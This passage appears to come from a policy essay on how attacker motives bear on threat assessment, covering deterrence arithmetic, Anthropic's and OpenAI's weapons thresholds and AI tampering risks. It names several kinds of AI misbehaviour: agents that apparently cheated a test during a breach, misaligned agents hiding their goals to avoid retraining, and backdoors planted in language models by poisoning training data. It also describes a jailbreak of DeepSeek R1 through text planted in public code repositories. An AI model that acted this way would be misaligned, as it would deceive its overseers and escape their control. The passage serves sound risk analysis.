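The record probably undercounts purely malicious people, because they would be harder to catch. Kaczynski evaded capture for nearly 20 years, and the FBI found him only after his brother recognised the style of his published manifesto. Someone with no cause would have no reason to publish anything, and might prefer his attack to look like an accident or a natural outbreak. A very large attack would still leave many bodies, so it would be harder to hide than the culprit's motive.

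Foiled plots are biased in the same direction. Police learned about R.I.S.E. from its own recruits, but nobody can inform on a plotter who tells no one. Discovered plots are therefore more often the work of groups, and groups usually need a shared cause. This may explain some of the apparent importance of ideology. The record also leaves out people who never attempted an attack.

Accounts of motive are unreliable even in solved cases. Before Kaczynski's sentencing, prosecutors changed their emphasis and said that he had no real concern about nature or technology and simply wanted to kill people, according to a 1998 news report that Hartigan reposted to a mailing list. The Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences* reports that Kaczynski told the court the prosecutors' memorandum was false and that they hoped to discredit his ideas by discrediting him.

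A writer in Smithsonian magazine argues that treating Kaczynski's dissent as an illness suited his lawyers, who wanted to save his life, the prosecutors, who had begun to doubt that they could win a death sentence, and the judge, who did not want to give him a platform. Kaczynski was diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia in a court-ordered evaluation. He pleaded guilty rather than hear his own lawyers present him as insane, so no jury weighed the competing accounts.

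Kaczynski's journal is better evidence than anything he said after his arrest, but he wrote it partly for others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski's Journal*, he announces that he intends to start killing people and predicts that reporters will call his motives sick. He may therefore have presented himself as colder or more rational than he was. Bartkus's website is weaker evidence than the journal because he made it for an audience, and attackers who want to impress people have a reason to claim a grand cause or a frightening hatred.

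Fame also distorts the sample, because people remember the attackers who seem most unusual. The Shijiazhuang bombings of 2001 killed more people than these five cases combined, but few people outside China discuss them. Officials blamed a labourer who had grudges against relatives and neighbours and did not fit the popular image of a genius.

Lists of skilled people who attempted mass harm usually omit those who killed quietly. In 2002 a public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, had murdered 215 of his patients over more than two decades. He had training, access and his victims' trust, and the inquiry could find no obvious gain from most of the murders. He may have enjoyed the power or wanted the deaths themselves. Shipman denied the murders and killed himself in prison in 2004 without explaining them.

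## How an actor's motive changes the assessment of a threat

Defenders have to choose their protections before an attack, but investigators often learn the attacker's motive only afterward, if at all. Some protections depend heavily on what the attacker wants, and others hardly at all.

### Which defences work on which motive

A defender can pay an attacker to stay away, punish him afterwards, deny him the means to attack, detect the attack while he is preparing it, or limit the damage it does. The table shows roughly how well each works.

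| Defence | Selfish | Indifferent | Ideological | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | works if it exceeds the gain from attacking | works if paid in what it wants, unless it can simply take more | money seldom works, but concessions may | works only if he also wants something besides the harm |
| Punishment | works if likely and severe enough | works only if it would set back the goal | weak against people ready to die, stronger if it would hurt the cause | weak when the planned harm is large |
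| Denial of means | works, though he may turn to another crime | works until it finds a way round | works, though he may choose a simpler weapon | works, though he may keep trying for longer |
| Detection | stops him, and the fear of it deters him | works unless it learns where people look | works best on groups and on people who publish | works badly on someone who tells nobody |
| Limiting damage | reduces the harm but rarely the temptation | reduces the harm | reduces the harm and perhaps the publicity | reduces both the harm and the temptation |

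Software companies run "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to report security flaws. A selfish hacker can earn money legally from a flaw that he might otherwise sell to criminals. A hacker who wants the company's customers to suffer will keep the flaw to himself, unless the reward is worth more to him than their suffering.

Limiting the damage an attack would do can deter malicious people, because harm is what they want. A burglar doesn't care whether a householder is insured, but someone who wants to hurt the householder does, because insurance reduces the loss. In the earlier example of spite and deterrence, an attack that cost the attacker 1,000 was worth 10,000 to him because it would do 10 million units of harm. If vaccines and good hospitals cut the harm to 500,000 units, the attack would be worth only 500 to him, less than it cost, so he wouldn't carry it out. He would have to know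 about the vaccines, though, and he might look for a disease they don't cover.

Denying an attacker the means to do harm is usually a matter of degree. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how outsiders and insiders might tamper with AI systems, gives an example. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, in a language model by slipping about 250 poisoned documents into its training text. If the developer's filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens (fragments of words). But a very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so this would be only 0.00029 per cent of the total.

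A prankster would probably give up at that point, but a patient, well-staffed group might not. The illustration also assumes that larger models need no more poison than smaller ones. The experiments behind it tested models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the imagined model has nearly 400 times as many.

### Deterrence against denial

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One is deterrence, meaning more police and longer sentences. The other is denial, meaning controls on dangerous materials and equipment. Without either, selfish people will make 100 attempts a year that do 1 unit of harm each, and malicious attempts will do an expected *M* units. Deterrence stops 90 per cent of the selfish attempts and none of the malicious ones. Denial halves both kinds of harm. The harm that remains is:

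deterrence = 10 + *M*

denial = 50 + *M*/2

The two are equal when *M* is 80, and denial is better above that.

| Programme | Harm if *M* = 10 | Harm if *M* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 110 | 600 |
| Deterrence | 20 | 510 |
| Denial | 55 | 300 |
| Both | 10 | 255 |

If the government later funds both, and the two work independently, adding deterrence to denial saves 45 units whatever *M* is. Adding denial to deterrence saves only 10 units when *M* is 10, but 255 when *M* is 500.

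*M* is a chance multiplied by an amount of harm, and the chance may be tiny. An *M* of 500 could be a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody does 5 million units of harm. In almost every year that harm would not occur, and the government would see 10 units of harm under deterrence and 50 under denial. Officials who judged the programmes by their results could believe for centuries that deterrence was five times as good. If the true chance were one in 100,000, *M* would be only 50 and deterrence would be better. No existing record is long enough to tell these two chances apart.

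The assumption that deterrence never stops a malicious person is also too strong, because many people with a grudge are afraid of prison. If deterrence stopped a quarter of the malicious harm, denial would be better only when *M* exceeded 160. If it stopped half, denial would never be better.

Denial may also work less well on a very able attacker, who could make what he cannot buy. If denial stopped only a tenth of the malicious harm, *M* would have to exceed 400. The case for denial is therefore strongest against malicious people of ordinary ability, who don't much mind the punishment and can't evade the controls. Neither programme may do much against a malicious genius, and a government that seriously expected one would do better to spend more on limiting the damage.

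### Planning for the worst adversary or the likely one

Cryptographers largely ignore an attacker's motive and plan for what he might know and be able to do. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers today also assume that the attacker has enormous computing power and can get messages of his choosing encrypted.

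This works well partly because making a cipher much stronger takes little extra computation. AES, the most widely used modern cipher, uses 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Those 40 per cent more rounds come with about 340 trillion trillion trillion times as many possible keys. Few other security measures add so much protection for so little extra effort. A laboratory that doubles its guards, for example, pays twice as much for them and still has to trust them.

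There are two reasons to plan for the worst besides its low cost. First, attackers, unlike storms, adapt, so the chance of an attack depends on the defence. If a city guards its airport and leaves its water supply open because nobody has ever attacked it, the water supply becomes a more attractive target. Second, estimates of motive are poor, as Pinker's unmeasured fractions showed, and a planner who guards against the worst needs them less.

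A planner who weights adversaries by probability can reply that no budget could stop every adversary we can imagine. Cryptographers also assume that an attacker's computing power is limited, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could break almost every cipher in common use. In practice, people plan for the worst *plausible* adversary, and deciding who is plausible is a judgment of probability.

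In the deterrence example, suppose a planner knows that *M* is either 10 or 500. A planner who prepares for the worst always chooses denial, which leads to 35 more units of harm than deterrence if *M* is 10. Choosing deterrence leads to 210 more units than denial if *M* is 500. Weighting the two mistakes by their chances favours denial whenever the chance that *M* is 500 exceeds one in seven. Below that, it favours deterrence and so disagrees with planning for the worst. A planner who can't say whether the chance is 5 or 25 per cent therefore can't tell which choice the weighting favours, and might reasonably choose denial because wrongly choosing deterrence would do more harm.

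In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to tests of whether AI helps people do harm. Behavioural scientists usually take more care to avoid reporting a false effect than to avoid missing a real one. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety researchers to reverse this priority, because missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold would be worse than a false alarm. They also want tests to focus on the most a determined attacker could gain, rather than a typical user's average gain.

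Their measure is the uplift ratio, which is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They suggest that a study should have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. To claim that a model is safe, a developer would have to show that its effect lay within limits set in advance, and finding no significant difference would not be enough. By that standard, the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners could not support a claim of safety.

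The ratio can mislead when the number of attackers matters. Suppose 1,000 people try a harmful task. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, the uplift is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give the model the highest level of scrutiny. If 10 people succeed without AI and 40 succeed with it, the uplift is only four, below the example threshold of five, even though AI has added 30 successful attackers instead of one. Researchers could avoid this problem by also reporting the difference in the number of successful attackers.

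### What it costs to assume malice

The worst-case rule makes most sense when false alarms do little harm, but they often do a lot. In the earlier example, two agents can split 100 units equally or fight and keep 20 each. Suppose one B in 100 is malicious and would use the deal to leave A with nothing. An A that always makes the deal gets 49.5 units on average, while an A that always fights gets 20, so assuming malice loses A more than half of what it could have had. But if a malicious B would make A lose 10,000 units, making the deal would be worth −50.5 on average and A should fight, even though 99 of the 100 it fought would have kept the bargain.

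The calculation treats B's attitude as fixed, but suspicion can make the other side more hostile. A state that arms because it expects an attack looks to its neighbour as if it is preparing one. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real strike, and Soviet air units in East Germany went on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. NATO did not intend to attack, so any risk came from the two sides' suspicion of each other.

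Assuming malice can also lead a defender to overlook the easiest remedy. An employer who decides that an angry employee only wants to hurt the firm won't offer the apology that might have satisfied him. A developer who treats every misbehaving AI system as an enemy won't look for a badly designed reward, which is a much more common cause of misbehavior than malice.

Restrictions also burden harmless people. Suppose 10 million people a year ask an AI model questions about dangerous germs, and 10 of them want to kill. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everyone else would stop 9 of the 10, but it would also block about 100,000 students, doctors and researchers. Screening leaders raises the same problem, but it is far more severe here because malicious people are so much rarer.

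The filter could still be worth having. If each blocked person loses an hour worth $20, the total cost is $2 million. If each of the 9 killers had a one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, the filter would save 90 lives a year on average, at about $22,000 each, which is a low cost for saving a life. If the chance were one in 10 billion, each life saved would cost more than $2 billion. The $20 estimate may also be too low, because a few of the people blocked might be working on a vaccine.

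Developers can reduce this burden by exempting people they trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, allows such exemptions. In an October 2024 plan that it still publishes (Anthropic, 2026), the company proposed vetting partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their purpose was. But vetting again requires someone to judge motives, and respectable credentials are weak evidence of them, as Harold Shipman's career showed.

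Precautions inside a company cost money and slow its work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. A company would need some of this monitoring even if it didn't assume its agents were malicious, since the agents in that breach seem mainly to have been trying to cheat a test.

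Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures slow developers down so much that companies don't adopt them. They give the example of dividing the work on data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. This precaution against traitors can produce worse filters, and it concentrates power in the few people who do see everything, which can make a traitor among them more dangerous.

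### The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's policy

AI companies have to decide which adversaries to plan for when they write their safety rules. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and each describes the attacker by skill and resources.

A model crosses the threshold for known kinds of weapon if it could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science or engineering, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model crosses it if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have had to recruit. The weapons in question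 are those that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19.

Neither threshold mentions why the attackers want the weapon. This makes sense for a measure of capability, because a model that can guide a sadist through a procedure can also guide a fanatic through it. Anthropic does mention malice in its industry-wide recommendations for a much more advanced stage, when AI can automate the work of top research teams. It recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the fullest access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It includes a company's chief executive among the people to restrain, which comes close to the concern about malice in people who hold power.

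Motive affects Anthropic's rules less directly. For the most demanding thresholds, the company would base its security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Two companies or states under such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their models. This is a judgment about intent, since the regime would not change their ability to steal models.

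Anthropic has several times changed which attackers its safety policy addresses. According to its version history, it added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons, which had referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls that change a clarification. Excluding insiders limits what Anthropic promises under the standard, but it isn't evidence that malicious insiders are rare.

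Anthropic tests its safeguards by paying outsiders who find ways past the filters on its models. In February 2026 it set a goal of matching their combined results with its own methods, so that it might eventually stay ahead even of state-backed attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October with an automated system. The outsiders have no wish to harm anyone, but they can stand in for malicious attackers because a trick that defeats a filter works whoever finds it. They are less useful for estimating how long someone who badly wanted to do harm would keep trying.

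### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also divides attackers by skill. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

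That last condition removes skill from the assessment. A person would need only access to such a system and the wish to do harm, and a system with an unwanted goal of its own could do harm without a malicious person. OpenAI says it would stop developing a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026. The company's *Path to Astra* names Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

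The description of the High level doesn't specify how many novices a model would have to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the wording could cover a model that enables 0.01 per cent of novices or one that enables all of them. If 10,000 novices wanted to make a biological weapon, the first model would enable only one of them.

### Ranking the people who might tamper with AI

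Banerjee and Aarne say more about motive than either company does in its weapons thresholds. They describe four kinds of actor who might secretly corrupt an AI system, and say what each wants, what each can do and what would happen to each if caught.

| Actor | Motive | Ability and resources | If caught | How likely to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | rivalry, intelligence, sabotage | very high, with few budget limits | diplomatic costs, retaliation | most likely |
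| Insiders | ideology, foreign recruitment, grievance | high, with legitimate access but only one person's resources | prosecution | moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | goals that emerged in training | depends on the model and where it runs | retraining or shutdown | probably not yet able, perhaps soon |
| Terrorists | political aims, military advantage | moderate at best, with tight budgets | military retaliation, prosecution | moderately likely, with less chance of success |

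None of the four actors wants harm for its own sake, though an insider with a grievance comes close. This matters because Banerjee and Aarne rely partly on fear of consequences to deter them. A state has an economy and allies to lose. A misaligned AI agent might avoid an attack that could lead to its retraining, but the risk of retraining also gives it a reason to hide its goals.

One threat assessment leaves out criminals who are after money, because corrupting a model would be difficult and would pay less than theft or ransom. A hedge fund's rivals might try to bias its trading model, but they would find it hard to predict the effect on the market and to escape the regulators. Considering motive simplifies the assessment here by excluding a whole class of able attackers who would not find the attack profitable enough. The same reasoning would not exclude someone who was willing to lose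 money to do damage.

People with no apparent wish to do harm can also have the skills to do it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted text in public code repositories that later let users get past the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. A malicious person with his skill could presumably have attempted something worse.

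### How many attackers the documents assume

Neither company's weapons thresholds nor the four profiles in *AI Integrity* include an estimate of how many people or groups would want to carry out an attack. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons includes a rough figure of perhaps hundreds, but this is for the world-leading specialists a model might replace. OpenAI associates its High level with more frequent terrorist attacks, which implies that some people want to attack but lack the means. Banerjee and Aarne judge how likely each kind of actor is to try. They also warn that AI could give large numbers of moderately skilled attackers abilities that once required a state's resources, but they don't estimate how many.

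A company that plans for the worst can defend leaving motive out of its threat assessment, because one able attacker is enough to justify a safeguard. The omission is harder to defend when the safeguard is costly, because the expected number of able attackers depends on how many people want to attack as well as on what the model can do.

Companies could publish a range for how many people want to attack and say whether their decision would depend on where in that range the true number falls. A cheap filter might be worth having even if the number is at the low end, but a rule that kept most biologists from using the best models might be worth having only if it is at the high end.
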